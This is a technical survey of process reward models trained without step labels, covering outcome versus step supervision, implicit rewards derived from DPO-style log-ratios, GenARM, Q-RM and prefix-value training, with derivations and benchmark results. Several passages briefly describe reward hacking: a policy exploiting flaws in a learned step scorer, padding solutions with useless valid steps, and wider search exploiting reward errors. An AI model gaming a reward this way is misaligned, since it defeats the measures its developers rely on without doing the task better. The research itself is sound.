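# Step-level reward models trained without step labels: from sequence-level supervision and from demonstrations alone

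## What a step reward is, and why step labels are scarce

A process reward model (PRM) is a model that scores each step of a language model's output, given what came before that step. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, to train language models by reinforcement learning, and to find where a long piece of reasoning went wrong. The most direct way to train a PRM is to use step labels, which are judgements of single steps by a person or a machine, but these cost far more than checking the final answer. Researchers have therefore tried to get step scores from cheaper data, either one label per complete output or good examples without bad ones. They disagree about how well this works, partly because "step reward" has more than one meaning.

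### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Given a prompt $x$, a language model writes its output $y_1, \dots, y_T$ one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, treats this as a sequence of decisions. The state before token $t$ is the prompt and the tokens written so far, $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, and the action is the next token $y_t$. The language model is the policy, the rule for choosing actions, and it gives each possible action a probability $\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$. The next state $s_{t+1}$ is always $s_t$ with $y_t$ added, whereas the result of a robot's action can be uncertain, since a robot that reaches for a cup may miss it.

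An action can also be longer than a token. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each line of a solution as one action, and the same notation works if $t$ counts lines. Lines are easier to label than tokens, because a person can judge whether "4 packs cost 8 euros" is right but can hardly judge whether the token "cost" is.

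In many tasks the only reward comes at the end: $R(x, y)$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Two further quantities follow from it. The prefix value is the expected final reward when the policy continues from a given partial output,

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t],$$

and one can estimate it by sampling a number of continuations (rollouts) and counting how many succeed. The advantage of a step is the change in prefix value that it brings about,

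$$A^\pi(s_t, y_t) = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t).$$

The advantage equals this difference because each transition is deterministic and no reward arrives before the end. Summing the advantages over a whole output cancels the intermediate values and leaves $R(x, y) - V^\pi(s_1)$, the final reward minus the reward expected from the prompt alone.

### Outcome and process reward models on one solution

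An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a complete output. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an ORM as a model that takes a question and a response and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. It defines a process reward model (PRM) as one that takes the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and returns the probability that the current step is correct.

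Suppose pencils come in packs of three at 2 euros a pack, and Maya buys 12 pencils and pays with a 20-euro note. She should get 12 euros in change. A model might write the solution below. The scores are invented to show what a good ORM and a good PRM should return.

| Step | Text | PRM score | ORM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 pencils make 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs | 0.97 | |
| 2 | 4 packs cost 4 × 2 = 6 euros | 0.04 | |
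| 3 | The change is 20 − 6 = 14 euros | 0.03 | 0.02 for the whole solution |

We can tell from the ORM score that something is wrong, but we need the PRM scores to find where. Step 3 subtracts correctly but starts from a wrong figure, so its label depends on the convention used. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, whereas someone who judged each step on its own would mark step 3 correct.

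A wrong step can also lead to a right answer. In one problem from the same paper, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model worked out 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got 12, which is correct. An ORM's training label for this solution is "correct", although a PRM's label for its last line of reasoning is "incorrect".

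Despite the name "outcome reward model", Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to predict after every step whether the final answer would be right, so its output partway through a solution estimates the prefix value. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes whether a reward model scores steps from whether its training data contain step labels. A model can score every step even if each output in its training data had only one label.

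### Validity, prefix value and advantage

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write that the usual kind of PRM predicts "correctness, plausibility, or progress". Although these are different quantities, they give one formula for all three, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the question and the steps so far. A high score might mean that the step is valid, that the partial solution is likely to succeed, or that the step raised the chance of success.

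Imagine a harder problem, half-worked, from which the policy reaches the right answer 30% of the time. The figures are again invented.

| Next step | Valid? | Prefix value afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true remark that leads nowhere ("12 is an even number") | yes | 0.30 | 0 |
| The idea that cracks the problem | yes | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| A sound but laborious method, on which the policy tends to slip | yes | 0.10 | −0.20 |
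| A slip that the policy usually notices and corrects | no | 0.28 | −0.02 |

The useless remark gets full marks for validity, a low prefix value because the solution will probably fail, and an advantage of exactly zero. The mismatch is worse for the laborious method, which is not a mistake but which a policy trained on advantages will learn to avoid. The slip in the last row is hard to detect by inferring validity from success, because it barely lowers the chance of success.

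Validity also differs from the other two in not depending on which model continues the solution. The prefix value of a partial solution goes up when a stronger model continues it, even though the text is the same. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that step labels estimated from sampled continuations are highly sensitive to the sampling policy for this reason, and that self-correction by the policy leads to overestimates.

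But judging a step's validity requires a standard of correctness, which some tasks lack. For agents, language models that act through tools such as a web browser, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. For example, an agent that clicks the wrong link is sometimes exploring rather than making a mistake.

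### What people do with step scores

The simplest use is best-of-N, which samples N outputs and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A PRM returns a list of scores per output, which must be combined, for instance by taking their product or minimum. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions per problem and used a variant that pools the scores of solutions with the same final answer. For a model fine-tuned on worked solutions, a plain majority vote over the 96 gave a wrong final answer on 22.3% of problems. Selection with the ORM cut this to 14.8%, and with the PRM to 14.1%. They also tried picking the best candidate at each step instead of at the end, which did slightly worse; often all 96 candidates for a step made the same mistake.

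In reinforcement learning, step scores supply rewards during the output instead of only at the end. This helps with credit assignment, which means working out which steps contributed to the success or failure of the result. However, *VeriGate* (2026) describes a PRM as a learned model with systematic flaws, which a policy trained against it can exploit without reasoning any better (reward hacking). The risk also depends on what the score measures. If every valid step earns one point, a policy can raise its total by adding valid but useless steps, whereas such padding adds no reward if steps are scored by their advantages.

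First-error detection is the task of finding the earliest wrong step in a solution, or reporting that there is none. A PRM can do this by flagging the first step that scores below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, that is step 2 in the pencil solution. The scores need to measure validity for this use, and prefix value is a adequate substitute only where errors reliably make the result wrong. First-error detection remains hard for current models, according to *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), and researchers commonly measure it with the ProcessBench benchmark.

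### The first human step labels

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a natural-language task. They used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if any. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The second criterion goes slightly beyond validity, because it also partly reflects how the step affects the chance of success.

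Good annotators were hard to find. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed a test that required them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of those 21. The final dataset had 9,856 step labels, covering 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had used the same problems to filter them. Agreement was much weaker on solutions that reached the right answer, where a check of the final answer would miss any faulty steps. Raters agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole reasoning in these solutions was correct, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.34.

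Although the ORM was trained only on outcome labels, its predictions for the 913 steps of 162 held-out solutions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels 77% of the time. This result surprised the researchers and is the finding that matters most for later work.

Part of that gap is to be expected. At step 1 of the pencil solution, the outcome label is already "incorrect" because the final answer will be wrong, while the step label is "correct". A model that cannot predict the slip will agree with the step label. But this can't explain the whole gap. The researchers repeated the comparison on the last step alone, where the two labels differ only when wrong reasoning reaches a right answer, and the ORM still agreed more with the step labels. They guess that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than computing the answer itself. They warned against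 generalising, since wrong steps rarely lead to right answers in mathematics, but in other domains bad behaviour may well help to produce highly rated outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which rewards a model's written verification only for a correct verdict on the outcome, relies on the similar condition that the validity of the steps determines the outcome.

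The ORM also worked well as a reward for training. Uesato and colleagues measured trace error: among solutions with a correct final answer, the share that contain at least one wrong step. For models that had seen almost no worked solutions, reinforcement learning on final answers alone gave a trace error of 12.4%, compared with 5.5% for reinforcement learning on the ORM's scores. Their best model trained with human step labels and reinforcement learning had 3.8%. These figures are uncertain because the raters sometimes disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters see it, the 5.5% falls to 2.6% and the 3.8% to 0.5%; if one rater is enough, they rise to 8.4% and 7.1%.

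### PRM800K and the price of a label

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed in 2023 with harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and about eighty times as many labels. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports that their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers rated each step −1, 0 or +1, with 0 for steps that are not wrong but make no progress, such as a first line that restates the question. To get more from each label, the team favoured convincing but wrong solutions for labelling, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

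The system solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test problems when it used the resulting PRM to choose among sampled solutions, and process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues had found similar final-answer error under both. The two studies used different problems and numbers of labels, so it is hard to say which made the difference. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* presents the method as possibly both more capable and better aligned, if the results hold outside mathematics.

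Labelling on this scale takes a lot of time. In an example record that OpenAI published with the data, the labeller spent over four and a half minutes on one solution and stopped at the first error, in the third step. At that pace, labelling 75,000 solutions would take about 5,800 hours, though one record is weak evidence of the average time.

According to *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), $N$ questions with $n$ sampled solutions each and $m$ steps per solution require on the order of $Nnm$ judgements for step labels and $Nn$ for outcome labels. The gap therefore widens as solutions get longer. Where each question has one known answer, a program can compare every sample with it, so only $N$ reference answers are needed. PRM800K's figures give 800,000 step judgements, compared with 75,000 outcome judgements or 12,000 reference answers.

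Labelling a wider variety of problems may help more than adding labels to the same ones. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* reports that PRMs trained on 100,000 samples labelled by another language model beat PRMs trained on 369,000 samples from PRM800K, and attributes the gain to the wider variety of problems. The two datasets also had different labellers, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

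### Two cheaper kinds of data

Sequence-level supervision is one label or preference per complete output, such as "final answer correct" or "this answer is better than that one". *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* describes such a label as giving only the total reward of the whole sequence, and a preference as showing only which of two totals is larger. The label "wrong" on the pencil solution is equally consistent with a mistake at step 1, 2 or 3. But a large collection of labels holds more information than any one of them. If solutions with "4 × 2 = 6" nearly always fail, and solutions that share the first line but not the second often succeed, the labels together suggest that the mistake is in the second line.

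A demonstration is an example of good output, with no bad output to compare it to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts training on demonstrations, which updates the model token by token, with feedback on whole responses, which also shows the model what to avoid. Demonstrations are denser data in one respect, because they supply a good next token at every position, but they give no information about the other tokens that could have come next. A demonstration containing "8 euros" doesn't show that "eight euros" would be just as good or that "6 euros" would make the solution wrong, because neither appears in it. It also doesn't show how much each token mattered. If the demonstrations contain no mistakes, they don't show how to continue well after one.

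## The view that a sequence-level reward model already contains step rewards

In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that whole-output labels can yield step scores without further work, such as sampling many continuations from every step. If the reward model has a certain mathematical form, training it on whole outputs also produces a score for every token. They call the result an implicit PRM.

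### A reward made from two probabilities

An ordinary ORM is a language model with an added layer that turns a finished text into a number. It will also return a number for half a solution, but if it saw only complete solutions in training, we have little reason to trust that number. Where Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM on every prefix, Yuan and colleagues compute the reward from the probabilities that two language models give to the output. One is the model in training, $\pi$, and the other is a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from which training started:

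$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale, the logarithm is natural, and all probabilities are conditional on the prompt. An output scores high if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference. Training adjusts $\pi$ using a loss that compares $r(y)$ with a label for the whole output, such as "final answer correct", so it needs no step labels.

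A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm turns the reward into a sum:

$$r(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}.$$

Each term is the implicit process reward of one token, and the reward of a longer step is the sum over its tokens. The prefix score, $q_t$, is the total up to and including step $t$. Any number can be split into parts, so the argument for the implicit PRM depends on the fact that these particular parts carry information about what is likely to come next.

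### Why the prefix score looks ahead

The claim is that

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y_{\le t}\right],$$

where the expectation runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the output from the prefix $y_{\le t}$. To see why, undo the logarithm in the definition of $r$ and split each probability at step $t$:

$$e^{r(y)/\beta} = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{\pi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})}.$$

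Now average over the reference model's continuations. The left-hand factor depends only on the prefix, so it stays as it is. The average of the right-hand factor is

$$\sum_{y_{>t}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t}) \, \frac{\pi(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})} = \sum_{y_{>t}} \pi(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t}) = 1,$$

because the reference probabilities cancel and the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to all possible continuations add up to 1. What remains is $\pi(y_{\le t})/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})$. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $q_t$. Yuan and colleagues prove the same thing by induction, working backwards from the last token and cancelling one token at a time.

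So the prefix score is a kind of prefix value, and the reward of a step, $q_t - q_{t-1}$, is a kind of advantage. Neither measures validity. The average is also not the usual one. It exponentiates the rewards before averaging, which gives the best continuations extra weight, and $\beta$ controls how much. For a fixed reward function,

$$\lim_{\beta \to \infty} q_t = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r(y) \mid y_{\le t}], \qquad \lim_{\beta \to 0} q_t = \max_{y_{>t}} r(y).$$

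As $\beta$ goes from large to small, the score shifts from the mean reward over continuations to the reward of the best continuation.

Yuan and colleagues count this as an advantage over estimates from sampled continuations. The share of continuations that succeed underestimates a prefix's value when a weak sampling model misses correct solutions, while giving full credit to any prefix with at least one success overestimates it. A score between the two could avoid both errors. But their inequality compares the mean, maximum and exponential average of the same learned reward, so all three are wrong if that reward is wrong.

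The choice of $\beta$ also matters. They trained with $\beta = 0.05$, at which the exponential average can be far above the ordinary mean. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a prefix from which the reference succeeds 80% of the time has a mean of 0.80 and an exponential average of 0.99. A prefix from which it succeeds 1% of the time has a mean of 0.01 but an exponential average of 0.77. The second prefix scores nearly as well as the first, even though it almost always fails, because success from it is still possible.

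### A worked example

In a simple example with $\beta = 1$, a problem's solution has two steps. The reference model starts with step A or step B, each with probability 1/2. It succeeds 80% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B, and success earns a reward of 1. Assuming training has produced the policy $\pi$ that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference, $\pi$ "tilts" the reference by multiplying the probability of each successful output by $e \approx 2.718$, leaving the failures unchanged, and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The reference succeeds half the time overall, so the rescaling divides by $0.5e + 0.5 = 1.859$.

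The new probability of starting with A is $0.5 \times (0.8e + 0.2)/1.859 = 0.639$. The implicit reward of A is therefore $\log(0.639/0.5) = 0.245$, and the same calculation for B gives $-0.325$. The table lists these rewards next to the ordinary advantages under the reference policy.

| Output | Ordinary advantages (step 1, step 2) | Sum | Implicit rewards (step 1, step 2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
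| A, then success | +0.30, +0.20 | +0.50 | +0.245, +0.135 | +0.380 |
| A, then failure | +0.30, −0.80 | −0.50 | +0.245, −0.865 | −0.620 |
| B, then success | −0.30, +0.80 | +0.50 | −0.325, +0.705 | +0.380 |
| B, then failure | −0.30, −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.325, −0.295 | −0.620 |

The implicit rewards have the same signs as the advantages and roughly the same sizes. The rewards for a successful output sum to 0.380 rather than 1, because every output's total is reduced by 0.620, the logarithm of the rescaling factor. If $\pi$ is the tilted policy, we recover sensible credit for each step without step labels.

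### The earlier derivation from preference learning

The idea goes back to work on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023 to train a language model on pairs of outputs where people preferred one to the other. DPO uses the log-ratio above as its reward. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y^w$ to $y^l$ is $\sigma(r(y^w) - r(y^l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and trains $\pi$ to make the observed preferences likely. The original derivation treats the whole response as one action, so it doesn't define rewards for individual tokens.

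Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived it again with each token as an action. They start from the best policy $\pi^*$ for a given reward with a penalty for straying from the reference, and let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state under that policy, penalty included. Then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

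If the only reward comes at the end, the log-ratio of every earlier token equals the change in value the token causes. In the worked example, $V^*$ is 0.620 at the prompt, 0.865 after A and 0.295 after B, and the differences are the 0.245 and −0.325 found above. As with ordinary advantages, the log-ratios over a complete output sum to the total reward minus the value at the prompt. The value at the prompt is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels in the comparison and DPO does not require it.

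They also prove that any per-token reward function has an equivalent log-ratio form with the same preferences and the same best policy. Yuan and colleagues add that any loss on whole outputs works, not only DPO's, as long as the reward is a log-ratio. One such loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, which doesn't require pairs of outputs.

Early evidence that such models assign credit correctly was limited. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards changed at the altered words and barely anywhere else. Rafailov and colleagues gave only a handful of such examples and called for a larger study themselves.

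They also tried keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each point instead of one, which according to their derivation amounts to searching for high reward. This raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-chosen ones by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and worse, a typical sign of a search exploiting errors in the learned reward.

### What the proof leaves open

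The derivation of the identity uses no labels, only the fact that a language model's probabilities add up to 1, so the identity holds for any pair of models. If $\pi$ is a network with random weights, $r$ is noise, but $q_t$ is still exactly the exponential average of that noise. Rafailov and colleagues similarly observe that every language model is the best policy for some reward function, and that the training data determine how close that function is to the true one. The identity guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the learned reward for whole outputs, but not that either is accurate.

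Consistency is still useful because if $r$ were right for every complete output, it would determine the step scores, and they would be right too, in the sense of the exponential average. But to score one prefix correctly, $r$ must be accurate on every continuation the reference model might plausibly write, and almost none of that text is in the training data. A few continuations with rewards that are far too high can distort the average. The step scores therefore depend heavily on how well log-ratio rewards generalize to unfamiliar text, which is a known weakness, as the title of *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) indicates.

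For the empty prefix, the sum in the identity has no terms, so $q_0 = 0$ for every prompt, whether the reference model always solves it or never does. We can still compare scores for answers to the same question, but scores for different questions are not on a common scale. We also can't use the scores to detect, before the first step, that a problem is too hard.

The fixed starting value doesn't matter with DPO, for the reason given above, but it does with cross-entropy. That loss treats $\sigma(r(y))$ as the probability that the answer is correct, so it works best if $r$ is large and positive for correct solutions. If the reference solves a problem half the time, a reward shared equally by all correct solutions can't exceed $\beta \log 2$, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ must be 1. At $\beta = 0.05$ this limit is 0.035, so the predicted probability of correctness is at most 0.51. The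 model can score particular training solutions higher, but only by scoring other correct solutions lower. This may partly explain why cross-entropy did somewhat worse than DPO in the experiments, though nobody seems to have tested it.

### The experiment on MATH

Yuan and colleagues took 33,000 maths problems, sampled eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and checked the final answers. They trained the same model on these outcomes with four losses. DPO and NCA, a contrastive loss, use pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, while cross-entropy and KTO use single labelled solutions. For comparison, they reimplemented Math-Shepherd, which labels a step by sampling continuations from it, and trained it on the same problems.

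They tested every reward model by best-of-N on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The candidates came from three generators of very different strength, with $N$ equal to 4, 16 and 64. Each solution's score was its lowest step reward.

This scoring rule departs from the theory. The step rewards sum to the ORM score, so choosing by the sum would not have tested the step scores. But taking the minimum loses information. In the worked example, both outputs that begin with B get −0.325, although one of them succeeds.

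| Reward model | Mistral-7B, N = 64 | Llama-3.1-8B, N = 64 | Llama-3.1-70B, N = 64 | Average over all N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no reward training | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, reimplemented | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
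| Implicit PRM, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |

The figures are percentages of problems solved. The best implicit PRM beat Math-Shepherd by 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation for data collection and training as the cross-entropy variant of the implicit PRM. At similar accuracy, that saving is a strong practical reason to use the implicit PRM. The cross-entropy variant also improved all three generators when trained on only one labelled solution per problem.

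The accuracy results only partly support the paper's claim that its variants outperform the baselines. KTO scored below Math-Shepherd. Two publicly available PRMs, trained on other data, averaged 49.1, higher than both cross-entropy and KTO. Used alone, cross-entropy and KTO also failed to beat a plain majority vote, though combining their scores with the vote did. With the 70B generator, cross-entropy's accuracy fell from 70.6% with $N = 4$ candidates to 67.2% with $N = 64$. The results have no error bars, and with 500 problems the standard error of a single figure is around two points, so I would not read much into gaps of a point or less.

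The second row of the table is a control. Yuan and colleagues used the plain log-probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as rewards, without training it on their data, and it averaged 45.8. More than half of the improvement over a single sample therefore required no reward training. Meta had already trained this model on preferences, which may explain why it scores solutions so well.

They also found that the DPO variant performed practically the same, averaging 50.3, without the reference model in either training or scoring. They point out that the identity still holds with a uniform reference, which gives every token the same probability. But then the average in the identity runs over random strings of tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, and $q_t$ no longer resembles the chance that a half-finished solution will succeed. Since the scores selected answers about as well in that case, good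 best-of-N results can't confirm that $q_t$ reflects the chance of success.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the theory. The trained $\pi$ is still a language model and can attempt the problems itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of MATH-500 before this training, 25.8% after DPO, and 28.6% after cross-entropy training. Only KTO, which gave the worst reward model, raised the solve rate, to 46.6%. Yuan and colleagues describe this as an unexpected trade-off between scoring solutions and solving problems.

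The DPO variant's drop in accuracy from 0.452 to 0.258 also suggests a problem with its prefix scores. By definition, $\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If both accuracies come from ordinary sampling, $e^{r/\beta}$ must average $0.258/0.452 \approx 0.57$ over the reference model's correct solutions and $0.742/0.548 \approx 1.35$ over its wrong ones. The identity for prefix scores averages this same quantity, which is higher on average for wrong solutions. Some wrong solutions probably have very high rewards and dominate the exponential average, while the model still ranks typical solutions well enough for best-of-N. A model can therefore be useful for choosing answers and still estimate prefix value poorly.

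### Extra step labels made no difference

Yuan and colleagues also gave the DPO variant a second round of training on step labels from their version of Math-Shepherd. The average barely changed, going from 50.4 to 50.1 when calculated from the individual results, or from 49.3 to 49.2 according to the printed averages. This could mean that step labels add nothing to what an implicit PRM has already learned.

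They warn against this themselves. The step labels were noisy, as labels from sampled continuations always are, and a better training method might have got more out of them. Another reason for caution is that Math-Shepherd's labels estimate the chance of success from a step, which is close to what the implicit PRM already estimates. The experiment didn't include human judgements of validity, which would have added a different kind of information.

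### Other ways to build a sequence score from token scores

The log-ratio is one of several possible token rewards. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) drops the reference model and uses the plain log-probability $\log \pi_r(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ instead. These token rewards again sum to the reward of the whole response, and the paper trains $\pi_r$ on preference pairs with the usual loss. To steer a frozen language model, it multiplies that model's probability for each possible next token by $\pi_r(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$ and rescales.

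Their proof that this form is general enough takes one line. For any reward $r(x, y)$, subtracting $\log \sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$, where $z$ runs over all possible responses, gives the logarithm of a probability distribution. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change any preference between two responses. As with the log-ratio, this shows that a suitable $\pi_r$ exists but not that training will find it. A partial score now sums over all possible continuations with equal weight, however unlikely the frozen model is to generate them.

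GenARM nevertheless provides some of the better evidence that building the reward out of token scores helps. Xu and colleagues compared it with ARGS, a method that scores unfinished responses with an ordinary reward model. On 300 conversational prompts, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's response 65% of the time and ARGS's 26% of the time. GenARM also beat Transfer-Q, which writes out a continuation for each candidate token before scoring it, and took 7 seconds per response compared with Transfer-Q's 131. These tests concern helpfulness and harmlessness, and Xu and colleagues leave mathematics and code to future work.

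Summing plain log-probabilities puts long responses at a disadvantage, because log-probabilities are never positive and each extra token lowers the total. If the token scores are all positive, the sum favours long responses instead. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, where a network gives each token a score between 0 and 1. Ten tokens at 0.6 add up to 6 and twenty tokens at 0.4 add up to 8, so the longer text gets the higher total even though its tokens are worse. The problem is milder with log-ratios, which can have either sign. But Rafailov and colleagues show that the average log-ratio over tokens drawn from the reference model is never above zero, so log-ratios are not entirely neutral to length.

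Yang and colleagues therefore tried combining the scores with an average, a soft maximum, which depends mostly on the highest-scoring tokens, and a soft minimum, which depends mostly on the lowest. The best choice depended on the task. In summarising news articles, the average beat the sum on both datasets (for instance, 40.94 against 40.70 on ROUGE-1, a measure of overlap with a human summary), and the soft maximum did worst, at 39.98.

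They also trained a model to write five-word prompts for a text classifier, where one well-chosen keyword can account for most of a prompt's effect. Length is fixed in this task, so the sum and the average are equivalent. The soft maximum beat them on two of three datasets, but by half a point or less, which is within the variation between runs.

In the log-ratio form, the probabilities at each position must add up to 1, which forces a unique split of the total reward among the tokens. Yang and colleagues' network has no such constraint, so within its bounds it can shift credit from one token to another without changing the total. The labels alone therefore don't determine the split, which depends on what is easy for the network to learn, and nothing ties a token's score to what is likely to follow it.

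Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, object to using the log-ratio as a reward. A token's probability reflects how natural it is as well as how good it is, and a mistake can have a high probability. In one of their examples, the DPO reward model gave its largest rewards to line breaks rather than to the key amounts of money. Their alternative, Q-RM, uses a separate score $Z(s_t, y_t)$ that does not have to be a probability for generating text, and compares the average scores of two responses.

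Averaging removes the bias towards longer text, but the value of the prompt, $V^*(s_1)$, no longer cancels when the two responses differ in length. It cancels with sums because it is the same for both responses. Averaging divides it by each response's length, which leaves a remainder of $V^*(s_1)(1/N - 1/M)$ for lengths $N$ and $M$. If the prompt's value is 1 and the responses have 100 and 200 tokens, the remainder is 0.005. This is not negligible, because one point of reward spread over 100 tokens is only 0.01 per token.

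Chen and colleagues replace this remainder with a constant. They also drop the term that would make the scores at each position behave like probabilities, assuming that the best policy is almost certain of every token. The resulting loss is close to Yang and colleagues' average, with a fixed margin and no bounds on the scores. Chen and colleagues' theoretical link between $Z$ and the value of a token depends on these approximations.

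Q-RM still did well. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning (the PPO algorithm) to train a 3-billion-parameter model with each of several reward models of equal size. Average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was 52.6% with Q-RM, 48.5% with Yang and colleagues' average, 48.0% with the DPO reward model, 47.0% with the cross-entropy implicit PRM and 46.7% with an ordinary ORM. They did not test Q-RM for choosing among finished answers. On GSM8K, the ORM and the DPO reward model distinguished correct from incorrect solutions better than Q-RM but produced weaker policies, so a model's accuracy on whole outputs is a poor guide to the quality of its token scores.

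## The view that a step is worth the success it leads to

The implicit process reward derives step scores from a reward for whole outputs. A more direct approach is to train a model to predict how an unfinished output will turn out. A step's reward is then its prefix value or its advantage, and the difficulty is estimating these quantities with little compute.

### Copying the final label to every prefix

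The method that takes the least work needs no new data. It starts with an output labeled, for example, 1 for a correct final answer or 0 for a wrong one, cuts it off after each token, and gives every resulting prefix the same label. A model then learns to predict the label from the prefix. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained verifiers for GSM8K this way in 2021, and the ORM of Uesato and colleagues uses the same principle.

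A correct first line, such as that of the pencil solution, gets a 0 from solutions that later go wrong and a 1 from those that succeed, so the model has to settle on one number for both. If $f$ is its prediction for a prefix $s$ and $R$ is the final label, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(R - f)^2 \mid s] = \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s) + (\mathbb{E}[R \mid s] - f)^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $f$, so the best prediction is $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s]$, which is the prefix value. Cross-entropy has the same optimum. If seven in ten solutions that start with a given line succeed, the best score for that line is 0.7. This score measures the success of the policy that wrote the training data, whether human or model.

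Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, used this idea to reduce toxic language. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a very small language model, on 2 million comments that people had rated for toxicity. As a larger model generates text, the small one scores the text so far with each of the most likely next tokens added. The method then multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\beta\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the score affects the probability. This gave the lowest average maximum toxicity of all the methods they compared, and added about 3% to the computation needed to run a 65-billion-parameter model.

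Their loss doesn't exactly target the prefix value, however. In a text of $l$ tokens, the error at token $t$ has weight $t/(1 + 2 + \dots + l)$, so later prefixes count more, but short texts also count more than long ones at the same position. At token 5, the weight is 5/55 in a 10-token text and 5/210 in a 20-token text. The best fit therefore gives extra weight to the outcomes of short continuations.

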